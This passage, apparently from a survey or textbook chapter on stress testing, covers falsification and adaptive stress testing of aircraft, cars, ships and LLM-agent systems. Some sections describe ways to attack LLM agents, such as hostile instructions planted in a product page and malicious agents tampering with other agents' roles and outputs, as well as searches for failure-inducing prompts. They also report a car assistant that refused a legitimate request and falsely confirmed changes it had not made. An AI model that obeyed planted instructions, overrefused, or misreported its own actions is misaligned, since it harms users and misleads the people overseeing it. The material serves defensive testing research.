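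Splitting agents among several providers can make it more likely that some fail and less likely that all do. Suppose five providers serve 20 agents each, instead of one serving all 100, and each provider goes down independently in one run out of 1,000. The chance of losing at least 20 agents rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%, while the chance of losing all 100 through outages falls from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-15}$. Which arrangement is safer depends on how many agents the market can lose.

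Besides outages, common causes include monoculture collapse and errors in the shared price feed, which reach all the agents at once. In the invented market with seven possible trajectories, the run in which a hostile instruction reached all 100 agents had a probability of one in a million. If all the agents read the same supplier's product page, a single edit to that page would be enough to reach them all, and that run might well become the most likely failure. MA-Mesh has common causes of its own. Lee, Kim and Woo assume that the parts that detect and replace faulty agents keep running, and leave failures in those parts to the underlying infrastructure.

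### Likely text and likely events

Logs can show how often agents receive false messages, but the search also has to choose the words. A language model offers a convenient measure of plausibility here, because it assigns a probability to each word given the words before it (strictly, to each *token*, a word or piece of a word). Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole text:

$$p_{\text{LM}}(w_1, \ldots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}).$$

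If the search has to keep this number high, it can't fill the market with strings of nonsense that happen to confuse the agents.

But a likely text may describe an unlikely event. "The warehouse burned down last night" is an ordinary sentence, and the probability a language model gives it reflects how people write, which has little to do with how often warehouses burn down. Conversely, a message cut off in the middle of a number may be common on a bad connection, yet a language model would likely give it a low probability.

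Length also distorts the comparison. If each token has a probability of about one in four, a 10-token lie has a probability of about $10^{-6}$ and a 40-token lie about $10^{-24}$. A search for the most probable text would therefore nearly always pick the short lie, even if real fraudsters write long messages. Averaging over the tokens removes this effect, but the result is no longer a probability. A language model also divides the probability of a lie among all the ways of wording it, so a lie with a thousand natural phrasings can look less plausible than a lie with only two.

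It seems better to separate the event from its wording:

$$p(\text{disturbance}) = p(\text{event}) \cdot p_{\text{LM}}(\text{text} \mid \text{event}).$$

The probability of the event comes from logs, and the language model estimates only how likely the wording is for that event. Testers could then rank failures by the probability of the event and use the language model only to reject wording that nobody would write. This doesn't help much against an attacker, who can write fluent messages too.

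### Attackers who choose

The share of hostile agents is the strangest entry in the table, because faults happen at some rate but an attacker picks whatever works. Past frequencies may be a poor guide to attacks, since a trick that nobody has used can become common within a day of someone discovering it. Corso and colleagues call the search algorithm an "adversary". Like a human attacker, it can choose any disturbance, but each disturbance has a probability density in the search, and no such density describes a human attacker's choice.

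In Lee, Kim and Woo's tests with malicious agents, the attacker tampers with each agent's role, instructions or output with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. If one agent in a team of five writes the final answer, this attacker tampers with that agent in a fifth of runs, whereas a sensible attacker would do so every time.

Testers can give attackers a budget instead of assigning probabilities to their actions. They might assume that an attacker controls at most three of the 100 agents and can send 20 messages, then look for the most damaging use of these resources. They may find, for example, that three hostile agents are enough to triple a price, and this result doesn't depend on how often attacks occur. Testers still need a reason for choosing three, and they can base it on the cost of an attack. If registering an agent costs five dollars, an attacker with 1,000 dollars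 can register 200, so a limit of three is far too low.

Testers can also look for the worst case within a set of plausible disturbances. The set has to be based on what an attacker can do within limits such as the maximum message length and the tools an agent has permission to call. Basing it on what ordinary participants usually do, for instance by excluding every message with a low probability under the disturbance model, would remove the unusual moves an attacker is most likely to try.

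Another reply keeps the probability but applies it to the attacker's presence. If an attacker is present in a share $q$ of runs, then

$$P_{\text{fail}} = (1-q)\,P_0 + q\,P_1,$$

where $P_0$ is the failure probability without an attacker and $P_1$ the probability with one who uses a given budget as well as possible. Suppose the market fails in one run out of 1,000 without attackers, and an attacker succeeds 40% of the time. If attackers are present in one run out of 200, the total is about 0.003, and they cause two thirds of the failures. If they are present in one run out of 20, the total is about 0.021.

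So the answer depends heavily on $q$, the number testers know least about. $q$ also changes with the result, since more attackers will come if attacks are profitable. Testers would therefore do better to publish $P_0$ and $P_1$ separately, along with the budget they assumed. Anyone with a better estimate of $q$ could then combine the two, and a market that admits strangers could use a higher $q$ than a company that runs all 100 agents itself.

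## Falsification and the search for any failure

Testers who want any failure, likely or not, can treat the search as an optimisation problem. Corso and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{x}} c(\mathbf{x}),$$

where the cost $c(\mathbf{x})$ is the score of the run that the disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ produce. If the score is robustness, the search can stop at the first negative value. In the market of 100 purchasing agents, with a price limit of 30, a run in which prices peak at 12 costs 18.

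Testers have no formula for the slope of this cost function, so the algorithm has to use the simulation runs to learn where to search. The function usually has many local minima, which are sequences that are far from a failure but whose cost rises with any small change. An algorithm that accepts only improvements gets stuck in one of them.

### Searching over whole sequences

*Simulated annealing* starts with a random sequence of disturbances, changes it slightly and runs the simulator again. If the cost falls, it keeps the new sequence $\mathbf{x}'$. If the cost rises, it keeps the new sequence anyway with probability

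$$\exp\big(-\beta\,(c(\mathbf{x}') - c(\mathbf{x}))\big),$$

and $\beta$ grows as the search goes on. Suppose a change lowers the market's peak price from 12 to 11, which raises the cost from 18 to 19. With $\beta = 0.5$, the algorithm accepts this worse sequence 61% of the time, and with $\beta = 5$, less than 1% of the time. It therefore wanders widely at first and settles down later.

*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of sequences, in which those with a low cost are more likely to become parents. Crossover joins parts of two parents, such as the first 20 steps of one and the last 30 of the other, and mutation changes a few disturbances at random. If a false message at step 5 and duplicate orders at step 30 each raise prices a little, crossover can put them in the same run. Evolutionary search is not guaranteed to reach the minimum, but Corso and colleagues report that it has worked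 on problems with very large input spaces, including software that keeps several aircraft apart.

Both methods only require the simulator to accept a sequence and return one number, so its owner can keep everything else private. The same is true of Bayesian optimization, which fits a fast statistical model to the returned numbers. However, these methods get no information from the middle of a run, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

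### Growing a tree of states

The *rapidly-exploring random tree* comes from robot path planning. It starts with a single state of the simulation and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random target from the space of possible states, such as two aircraft at the same height and 2,000 feet apart.
2. Find the state in the tree that is nearest to the target.
3. From that state, look for a disturbance that moves the simulation towards the target.
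4. Simulate the disturbance and add the resulting state to the tree.

The random targets make the tree grow into unexplored regions, and many runs share the same early steps, which saves computation. But the simulator must output its state after every step, and it must either restart from a stored state or replay the disturbances exactly from the beginning.

The algorithm also needs a measure of distance between states. For aircraft, the distance between positions is a natural starting point, but an aircraft close to the target may be flying away from it. Corso and colleagues describe a version that uses the estimated time to reach the target instead.

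Distance is much harder to define for the market. Saving a state is fairly easy, because the agents' memories are text and testers can store the models' replies. But two markets with identical prices may differ because 60 agents have read a rumour in one and none have in the other. A distance that ignores the rumour treats them as the same state, and testers would have to know in advance that rumours matter to include it. Many random targets would also be impossible, such as a tripled price in a market where nobody has ordered anything. Corso and colleagues warn that tree planners may do poorly when the simulation can reach only a small part of the state space.

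One variant works backwards from a failing state, and it did better at finding rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system. To use it on the market, testers would have to start with a tripled price and invent memories that could have led 100 agents to that price.

### Choosing the next disturbance

Reinforcement learning produces a *policy*, a rule that picks the next disturbance based on the current state. The algorithm receives a reward at each step, usually the negative of the cost, and adjusts the policy over many runs to increase the reward. Unlike a fixed sequence, a policy can respond when the system behaves differently from the last run, which makes it suited to testing language models. Monte Carlo tree search, used in the first adaptive stress tests, is also a reinforcement learning method.

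Many of these algorithms need only a simulator that can reset and move forward one step at a time. They usually also observe its state, but Corso and colleagues describe a version that replaces the state with the history of disturbances. Training can take many runs, and the procedures are complex and sometimes brittle.

Some of the algorithms estimate a value for every possible disturbance, so they need a short list. In the market, eleven possibilities for each of 100 agents give $11^{100}$ combinations at every step. If testers allow at most one disturbance per step, the list shrinks to 1,001 entries, but the policy can no longer make two agents fail in the same step.

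| Method | What the algorithm builds | What the simulator must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing, evolutionary search | Whole sequences | The cost of a complete run |
| Rapidly-exploring random tree | A tree of states | The state after each step, a way to restart or replay, and states that testers can compare by distance |
| Reinforcement learning | A rule for the next disturbance | Reset, single steps and usually the state |

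### The tools

When Corso and colleagues surveyed the software in 2020, two free toolboxes, S-TaLiRo and Breach, had become the standard for comparison. Both run in MATLAB and test models written in Simulink, a block-diagram language for prototyping. The user supplies the model, the ranges of its inputs and a requirement in temporal logic. The tool converts the requirement into a robustness value and minimises it with simulated annealing, a genetic algorithm or another optimiser. If it finds an input sequence that breaks the requirement, it returns that sequence.

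Newer tools use other algorithms. FalStar combines tree search with optimisation and can call Breach's solvers, while falsify, which had no public code, relies on deep reinforcement learning. The AST Toolbox, a Python package, does not require Simulink or temporal logic. The user writes one function to start the simulator, another to advance it by one step and report any failure or how close the run is to failure, and a third to check whether the run has ended. The AST Toolbox's interface would probably suit the market best of these.

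Developers have compared falsification tools in an annual competition, ARCH-COMP, since 2017. In 2019 the tool falsify was the most successful and needed only one simulation on some problems, but that count excludes the simulations used to train it.

### Falsifying a language-model application

Most of these tools search over numbers, but people write to a chatbot in sentences. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) makes requests searchable by describing each one with discrete features. For an in-car assistant that recommends places to go, content features include the type of venue, the cuisine and the minimum rating, while style features include politeness and slang. Perturbations delete words, add fillers such as "hm" or replace words with ones that sound alike, as a speech recogniser might.

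STELLAR starts with random combinations of features, and a language model turns each into a request, such as one for an Italian bar with a rating of 4. The application answers, and a second language model scores the answer. For the in-car assistant, a formula also compares the venues returned with those requested. An evolutionary algorithm then swaps and mutates the features of the requests that got the worst answers, and the cycle repeats.

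Sorokin and colleagues ran tests on SafeQA, in which six language models received harmful requests; NaviQA-I, an open-source venue assistant; and NaviQA-II, an industrial venue assistant from BMW. They compared STELLAR with random search, T-wise testing, which aims to cover the combinations of every four features, and ASTRAL, an earlier safety-testing tool. STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as these baselines, and up to 4.3 times as many.

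These failures were not rare. Depending on the model, between 24% and 80% of STELLAR's tests failed. In later experiments with about 900 tests per run, random search found about 16 failures in its least productive setting, a rate of nearly 2%. The experiments don't show whether STELLAR's advantage would hold for failures as rare as one in 100,000. SafeQA also has only 5,600 feature combinations, so testing them all at 450 tests an hour would take about twelve hours.

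### Many failures or many kinds of failure

Once STELLAR finds a weak spot, it keeps producing variations on it. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, therefore keep an archive of the failures found so far and reward new requests for differing from them. They also replace some of the weakest requests in each generation with new ones. STELLAR-D draws the replacements at random, while STELLAR-DS draws several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one furthest from the archive.

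They added CarQA, in which an assistant controls lights, windows and heating, again in an open-source version and a BMW prototype. This gave five systems and 18 system-model combinations, on which they ran over a million tests. The table gives the average number of failures per two-hour run and the coverage, here the share of all known groups of similar failures that a method reached.

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-DS | Random search |
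|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQA | 207 failures, 50% | 120 failures, 58% | 77 failures, 65% |
| NaviQA-I | 136 failures, 75% | 91 failures, 86% | 50 failures, 82% |
| NaviQA-II | 196 failures, 94% | 147 failures, 99% | 125 failures, 94% |
| CarQA-I | 90 failures, 47% | 50 failures, 50% | 25 failures, 54% |

On the fifth system, BMW's car-control prototype, guided search found significantly more failures than the unguided methods with only one of the three models. Sorokin and colleagues conclude that diversified search, STELLAR-DS, detects failures at a rate comparable to plain STELLAR's. That seems generous, because STELLAR-DS found between a quarter and nearly a half fewer failures than plain STELLAR on the systems in the table.

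Random search does surprisingly well on coverage, partly because of how coverage was measured. For each combination of system and model, the same number of failures was sampled from every method, equal to the smallest number any method had found. Coverage therefore measures how varied a method's failures are in samples of equal size. A developer gets all the failures a method finds, and 207 failures may well include more kinds than 77, even if each is less likely to be new.

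Coverage also ignores how evenly the failures are spread, so they report normalised entropy as well. If a share $s_k$ of the failures falls into group $k$ of $K$, this is

$$-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k \ln s_k.$$

Suppose there are ten groups. One tool finds 200 failures, with 191 in one group and one in each of the others. Another finds 50, with five in each group. Both have a coverage of 100%, but the first has a normalised entropy of 12% and the second has one of 100%.

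A developer usually gains more from 50 varied failures than from 191 similar ones. If one repair fixes all 191, then 190 of them were redundant and took testing time that could have gone to other problems. Large numbers of similar failures help later, when the developer wants to find out exactly what triggers a failure or check that a repair works on every variant. It therefore seems sensible to search for varied failures first and then run an undiversified search around each kind that matters.

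### Grouping failures into modes

A *failure mode* is a group of failures with a common cause, ideally one that a single repair would remove. Sorokin and colleagues group failures automatically by converting each request and its answer into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, then merging the most similar ones. This takes little effort, but failures with similar text can have different causes.

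A language model summarised the failures of BMW's prototype car-control assistant before they were grouped. An expert with seven years' experience then reviewed 20 tests from each group and merged the groups into six types of failure. These included partly carrying out a request, confirming a change that had not been made, and refusing a legitimate request. In one refusal, the assistant was asked to "kill the fan" and replied that it couldn't answer, probably because a filter misclassified the slang as a threat.

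In the market, testers could group failures by repairing one weakness and repeating every failed run with the same disturbances and random seeds. The runs that now pass belong to the same mode. Some runs may belong to two modes because either of two repairs would prevent the failure, much as the aircraft collisions seldom had a single cause.

Corso and colleagues describe a method that searches for a *failure description*, a short temporal-logic formula such that every disturbance sequence that satisfies it leads to failure. For example, the single description "some agent receives a false message about a shortage in the first ten steps" could cover failures that start with agents 7, 31 and 88. The method has to sample sequences that satisfy a given formula, which is hard in general.

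### Absurd failures

Critics can object that falsification favours absurd scenarios. The objective function has no term for plausibility unless testers add one, and some algorithms favour extreme disturbances. For example, Las Vegas tree search, which FalStar offers, favours extreme and long-lasting disturbances because its designers expect them to cause failures more often.

A safety claim usually says that something never happens under stated conditions, so a single valid counterexample refutes it, however unlikely that counterexample is. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaT²*, give the example of a banking agent that may change an account only after the customer has correctly provided two of four personal details. If it raises the withdrawal limit for someone who gave only a date of birth, it doesn't enforce the policy. This failure matters even if few customers would try it, because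 a thief who learned of it could use it every day.

The counterexample must be valid, meaning that the scenario falls within the conditions the claim covers and the behaviour the tester expects is what the system is supposed to do. Lin and colleagues generated tests for customer-service agents and checked each test's scenario and expected behaviour against the agents' prompts, tools and documents. Depending on the domain, between 62.7% and 83.3% of their tests were valid with an explicitly defined expected behaviour, compared with 47.7% to 68.1% for an earlier tool, AgentEval. A failure on one of the remaining tests may show only that the tester expected the wrong thing.

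Invalid tests distort a search's results more when real failures are rare. Two experts judged 93.5% of a sample of NaviQA's requests valid, and at that rate 65 of every 1,000 requests would be invalid. If 2% of the valid requests exposed a real failure, there would be about 19 real failures. Even if only a third of the invalid requests were counted as failures, those 22 or so would outnumber the real ones. At one real failure in 100,000, nearly everything the search returned would be invalid, so somebody has to check each counterexample before anyone acts on it.

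The critics are right that falsification doesn't measure how often failures occur. The BMW expert's six types of failure are listed by how often they occurred, with partly ignored requests at the top, but the tests deliberately included requests to change up to three things at once. Drivers who ask for one thing at a time might rarely see this failure. A run in which the market's prices triple refutes the claim that they never do, but not the claim that they do so less than once in 100,000 runs.

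## Adaptive stress testing and the most likely failure

A simulated failure, such as a run in which the market's prices triple, may depend on a coincidence that will never happen in practice. Falsification can stop once it finds such a failure, but a developer deciding what to repair first needs to know which failures are likely. Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely failure by rewarding a learning algorithm for probable disturbances that end in failure.

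### From the formula to the reward

Lee and colleagues assume that the probability of each disturbance depends only on the simulator's current state. The probability of a whole run is then a product, and the most likely failure is the failing run that maximises it:

$$\max_{x_0, \ldots, x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E.$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $x_t$ is the disturbance and $E$ is the set of failure states. The assumption still allows disturbances that persist. For example, if an outage at a model provider usually lasts ten steps, the simulator can store the outage in its state and make the probability of an outage at the next step depend on it.

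To solve this problem with reinforcement learning, Lee and colleagues write it as a *Markov decision process*, in which a learner observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The learner's action is the disturbance. The simulator then runs the system under test and its surroundings for one step, which produces the next state. The reward has three parts:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

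$R_E$ is a bonus for failure, and $d$ is the *miss distance*, which measures how far the run stayed from failure. For aircraft, the miss distance is the distance between them at their closest approach.

The learner maximises the sum of its rewards, but the probability of a run is a product. Logarithms solve this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

$$\log \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

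Suppose one failing run has three disturbances with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, and another has three with probabilities of 0.3 each. The products are 0.0081 and 0.027, so the second run is more than three times as likely. Adding the probabilities would wrongly put the first run ahead, 1.81 to 0.9. Adding their logarithms gives −4.8 and −3.6, which puts the second run ahead. Sums of logarithms always rank runs in the same order as the products, because the sum is the logarithm of the product and a logarithm rises with its argument.

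Every failing run gets the same bonus, however severe the failure, so the ranking of failing runs depends only on the sum of the logarithms. Many reinforcement learning algorithms give less weight to later rewards, but Lee and colleagues weight all steps equally so that the penalty for an unlikely disturbance doesn't depend on when it occurs.

### How large the bonus must be

A failing run must also score higher than the safe runs. Suppose a failing run has a log-likelihood of −40, about that of the 36-second encounter between two aircraft, and a safe run has a log-likelihood of −5 and a miss distance of 30.

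| Run | Log-likelihood | Total with a bonus of 0 | Total with a bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | −40 | −40 | −30 |
| Safe, miss distance 30 | −5 | −35 | −35 |

Without a bonus, the search would return the safe run as its best result, even though it had already found a failure. The failing run wins only if

$$R_E > \log p(\text{safe run}) - d - \log p(\text{failing run}),$$

which is 5 in this case. Lee and colleagues state the condition loosely, as a sufficiently large difference between the bonus and $-d$. In one step of their derivation, they also replace the sum of logarithms with the product of probabilities while leaving the bonus and the miss distance unchanged. This keeps the failing runs in the right order, but it can change whether a failing run beats a safe one.

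The units of the miss distance also matter. Two aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision always stay at least 100 feet apart, so if the distance is measured in feet, a safe run loses at least 100 points and the 36-second encounter would normally score higher without any bonus. If it is measured in nautical miles, a safe run that passes at 600 feet loses only 0.1 points, and the bonus would have to be about 35 for the encounter to score higher.

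*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives failing runs a final reward of zero and subtracts a large constant from the reward of runs that end safely. The constant is 10,000 for a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart and 100,000 for a self-driving car. Giving failing runs an equally large bonus instead would rank the runs in exactly the same order. Including the miss distance in the reward is optional, but it can speed up training considerably, because without it the reward does little to distinguish one safe run from another before the learner has seen a failure.

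### Simulators that hide their state

The learner in a Markov decision process observes the state, but ACAS X's state is hidden. Lee and colleagues solve this problem by controlling the simulator's random numbers. A program computes these numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same numbers.

At each step, the search passes the simulator a seed. The simulator uses the seed to draw the pilots' commands from the disturbance model, then moves the aircraft forward by one second. It returns the probability density of the commands, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. The search has no access to the aircraft's positions or the commands. It identifies each state by the list of seeds that led there, and can return to that state by restarting the simulator and replaying the list.

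However, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* that the simulator has to report the probability of each disturbance, so only the system under test can be a complete black box.

In the market, the seed would also have to fix the language models' random choices. If a provider doesn't allow this, testers can replay stored replies.

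### Tree search over seeds

Lee and colleagues choose the seeds with *Monte Carlo tree search*, an algorithm best known from programs that play Go. It builds a tree in which each branch is a seed and each node is the state that a list of seeds leads to. Each iteration simulates one complete run:

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the algorithm picks a seed at each node it has already visited. It picks the one with the highest value of
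$$Q(s, x) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s, x)}},$$
where $Q(s,x)$ is the average total reward from that point on after choosing seed $x$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the state and $N(s,x)$ counts how often the algorithm chose that seed there.
2. *Widening.* There are far too many seeds to try them all, so each node starts with none. The algorithm adds a new random seed only while the node has fewer than $kN(s)^\alpha$ of them.
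3. *Rollout.* When the algorithm reaches a state that isn't in the tree, it adds the state and finishes the run with random seeds.
4. *Update.* It uses the rewards from the run to update the averages along the branch it followed.

The square root in the selection formula makes the algorithm return to seeds it has rarely tried. Lee and colleagues set $c$ to 100. If the algorithm has visited a state 100 times, it might have chosen one seed 60 times, with an average reward of −200, and another five times, with an average of −260. The formula gives about −172 for the first seed and −164 for the second, so the algorithm tries the second again. Lee and colleagues also set $k$ to 0.5 and $\alpha$ to 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds at a node after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000.

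The averages guide the search, but the goal is to find the single best run. That run often occurs during a rollout and never enters the tree, so the algorithm records the best run so far and returns its list of seeds at the end. Anyone with the simulator can replay the failure from that list.

Random seeds produce disturbances at the rates set by the disturbance model. This works well for aircraft, where a collision usually builds up from several mildly unlikely manoeuvres, each of which brings the aircraft closer together. It works less well if a failure depends on a single rare event. In the market with seven possible trajectories, agent 12 misreads a price in four runs out of 10,000. At that rate, a search of 2,000 runs would miss the event about 45% of the time. The miss distance can't guide the search until the event occurs, so the search would have hardly any advantage over plain sampling.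 Testers could instead let the learner choose the disturbances directly and use the log-likelihood to penalise the rare ones.

Each iteration also needs a complete run. For the market, 2,000 runs take at least 10 million calls to a language model, which would cost about $10,000 per search at a tenth of a cent per call. Storing the model's replies would avoid paying for the early steps again when they are replayed.

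### Collisions despite ACAS X

Lee and colleagues ran 100 searches on encounters between two aircraft, with up to 2,000 iterations in each. They drew the starting positions from the encounter model, favouring configurations that were likely to lead to a near mid-air collision. In 18 searches, the best run contained a near mid-air collision. For the other 82, they couldn't tell whether the search had missed one or none was reachable from that start.

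They also compared tree search with plain Monte Carlo on a laptop, giving both methods the same computing time. Tree search found more collisions as the time increased, while plain Monte Carlo found none at any time budget they tried. Comparing the methods by time rather than by number of runs was fair because tree search does extra computation between runs.

Lee and colleagues sorted the collisions into types by hand. Several followed the pattern of the 36-second encounter, and others came from the sudden manoeuvres by aircraft in level flight described earlier.

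Fast turns also contributed to failures. In one encounter, an aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended quickly. The turn shortened the time to closest approach, and the aircraft were almost head-on when they met. ACAS X has to estimate the other aircraft's full state from distance, angle and altitude. It did not reverse its advice.

In another group of cases, pilots manoeuvred against the advice during their reaction time before complying. ACAS X resolved most of these, and in most of those that ended in a near collision, the pilot had moved very aggressively in the wrong direction. Lee and colleagues note that pilots don't normally fly this way. The simulator allows it because a simulated pilot continues with random commands for five seconds after the first advice.

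These types gave the ACAS X developers concrete cases to study. The 18% depends on how the testers chose the starting positions and how long each search ran, so it isn't a collision rate.

### Failures in one system and not the other

A developer who replaces one system with another also wants to know whether the new one fails where the old one didn't. *Differential adaptive stress testing* runs two simulators in parallel with the same seeds, one with the system under test and one with the baseline. The reward combines both:

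$$R_E\,[\text{test fails}] - d_1\,[\text{test safe}] - R_E\,[\text{baseline fails}] + d_2\,[\text{baseline safe}] + \log p_1 + \log p_2.$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true when that simulator's run ends, and 0 otherwise. The two logarithms accumulate at every step before then. The learner's reward is highest when the test system fails while the baseline stays far from failure.

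The bonus has to be much larger here. If neither system fails, but the test system keeps the aircraft 600 feet apart and the baseline keeps them 5,000 feet apart, the learner earns 4,400 points before counting the log-likelihoods. If the test system fails and the baseline keeps them 500 feet apart, the learner earns the bonus plus 500. For equally likely runs, the failure scores higher only if the bonus exceeds 3,900.

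Lee and colleagues compared a later version of ACAS X with TCAS, the older system. They searched 2,700 starting encounters with 3,000 iterations each and kept the ten best runs from each search, 27,000 in all. Of these, 28 contained a near mid-air collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. When they reversed the roles of the two systems, they found 39 runs with a near mid-air collision under TCAS but not under ACAS X.

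The 28 collisions came from ten starting encounters, and the 39 came from 22. Runs from the same start often resemble each other, so the starts are a better basis for comparison. If the two systems were equally likely to yield a failure, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about 5% of the time. Lee and colleagues find the result reassuring because it agrees with earlier studies based on plain sampling. Those studies are better evidence of how much safer ACAS X is.

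In one failure of ACAS X, both aircraft were moving vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both pilots to level off, but they couldn't respond before the aircraft crossed in altitude. It then strengthened its advice in the same direction, which brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS gave no advice and the aircraft passed safely. Lee and colleagues link the failure to ACAS X deliberately waiting longer before alerting, which avoids many unnecessary alerts.

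In one failure of TCAS, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times. TCAS gave its first advice just as they crossed, so following it moved them closer. TCAS then reversed the advice, but the aircraft had crossed again before the pilots responded, and the new advice led to a third crossing and a near collision. ACAS X advised the pilots slightly earlier and did not reverse its advice.

Testers of the market could use the same method to compare two versions of the agents' instructions. The same seed produces the same disturbances only while both simulators remain in the same state, and with language models, one changed word may alter the conversation from the first step. Testers could use one seed for the faults and another for the models' replies, so that both versions at least face the same faults.

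### Flight plans, crosswalks and ships

Moss and colleagues applied AST to a trajectory predictor that was still under development. The software turns a flight plan into a detailed path for the autopilot. The learner chose waypoints and winds between San Francisco and Los Angeles. A failure occurred when the turn length the software computed differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's angle and radius. Running the software took a lot of computation, so they ran it only once per flight plan, after the learner had chosen all the waypoints. The table gives the results of 5,000 runs per method. The cross-entropy method, one of the baselines, gradually shifts its sampling distribution towards failure.

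| Method | Failures | First failure at run |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from a navigational database | 0 | None |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| AST with tree search | 4,394 | 61 |

AST made the software fail in 88% of its runs, but Moss and colleagues caution that some of the failures differ only slightly from one another. Many were due to two identical waypoints in a row, which is possible under their disturbance model but unlikely. Some of the failures that only AST found had waypoints that were close but not identical. In one, the waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn ran about three nautical miles past its intended end. The count of 4,394 failures therefore mostly reflects how thoroughly the search exploited a weakness once it had found it. The database runs found no failures, which suggests that published routes seldom contain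 such waypoints.

Moss and colleagues also report that the failures AST found were about 13 times as likely as those found by plain Monte Carlo. Their printed formula divides one logarithm by another, but the value of $4.5 \cdot 10^{-161}$ that they give for the cross-entropy method looks like a ratio of likelihoods instead.

Moss and colleagues changed the reward so that worse failures score higher. A run that ends in failure receives $(\log p - d) \cdot 100$, where $d$ is negative for failures. Multiplying by 100 raises the reward only if the failure is severe enough to make $\log p - d$ positive. By their definition, a discrepancy of 20 feet gives a $d$ of about −69. If the log-likelihood were −200, $\log p - d$ would be −131 and the reward would be −13,100, lower than that of almost any safe flight. The search therefore favors extreme failures over mild, likely ones. They warn that the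 reward may not suit other problems.

Koren and colleagues describe a test of a self-driving car that approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second from 35 metres away. The learner controls a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. At each step, the reward subtracts the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a disturbance is from its average, relative to its normal variation. This differs from the log-likelihood, which under a normal distribution falls with the square of that distance. For example, the reward favours two steps with distances of 0 and 5 over two steps with distances of 3 and 3, by −5 to −6, although the second pair is about 33 times as likely. A learner with this reward would tend to find one violent movement even where two moderate ones are more probable.

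A trained policy can be reused across encounters, while tree search starts again for each one. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to steer several ships into the path of another ship with a collision avoidance system. Their simulation connects separately built models of the ship's parts, which expose only their inputs and outputs. Instead of seeds, they used a recurrent neural network, which can infer part of the simulation's hidden state from its memory of earlier observations. The reward discourages abrupt changes of course so that the hostile ships move plausibly.

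Sitorus and colleagues report that the policy works across different encounters and can be adapted to another version of the collision avoidance system. Testing each new version would then take less effort, although a policy trained on the old version might fail to find new weaknesses.

### Searching for bad prompts

In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues applied AST to language models that control a simulated car on a highway. They froze the simulation at one moment and let the search change the prompt that described the traffic. The search could select cautious or aggressive driving instructions, hide the positions, speeds, accelerations or lanes, add sensor noise, remove the worked examples, or shuffle the order of the details. At least one kind of sensor data had to remain, so there were 240 possible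 prompt settings. The model answered five times under each setting the search tried.

Of the three measures of bad behaviour tried, two measure how much the model's five answers vary, and the third measures how badly the chosen actions turn out. The learner's reward at each step is the change in the measure $U$, which is $U_{k+1} - U_k$. Because $U$ starts at zero, the rewards add up to its final value, regardless of the order in which the search makes the changes.

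The reward has no probability term, so this search looks for the worst prompt settings rather than the most likely failure. The learner receives no penalty for hiding the lane data, even if lane sensors almost never fail. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that testers could add a penalty for unlikely sensor failures.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared a search of nearly all 240 settings with searches limited to about 60. Across three models, when the measure was the variety of answers, the settings that produced at least three different answers made up 45% to 46% of those visited in the full search and 43% to 47% in the limited ones. They conclude that partial searches are efficient. But 60 settings chosen at random would probably contain about the same share as the full set, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the search was steering towards bad prompts.

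With only 240 settings, testers can also try them all. Covering 20 traffic situations with five answers per setting takes 24,000 replies, which Chakraborty and colleagues estimate could cost more than $100. The market has $11^{5000}$ disturbance sequences, so success on 240 settings is weak evidence that tree search would work there.

### Can one run represent the rest?

Koren and colleagues argue that the most likely failure gives a bound on the likelihood of failures, since every other failure is at most as likely. This bounds the probability of each failing run, but not the total probability of failure. If a million different failing runs each had a probability of one in a billion, the system would fail once in a thousand runs. When the disturbances have ordinary probabilities, the probability of the most likely failure is a lower bound on the total. The market with seven trajectories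 fails at least four times in 10,000 runs, because agent 12's misread price alone accounts for that many.

The ranking also depends on the disturbance model, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that AST needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. If testers discover that agents misread prices only a third as often as assumed, the probability of agent 12's run falls from 0.0004 to about 0.00013, and the false message about a shortage, at 0.0002, becomes the most likely failure. If the simulator is otherwise the same, the runs already found still fail, so testers can recalculate their probabilities without rerunning them. It seems sensible to do this under several plausible models and give priority to failures that rank highly under most of them. But failures that the original search ignored as too unlikely would still be missing, so testers need a new search after a large change in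 the model.

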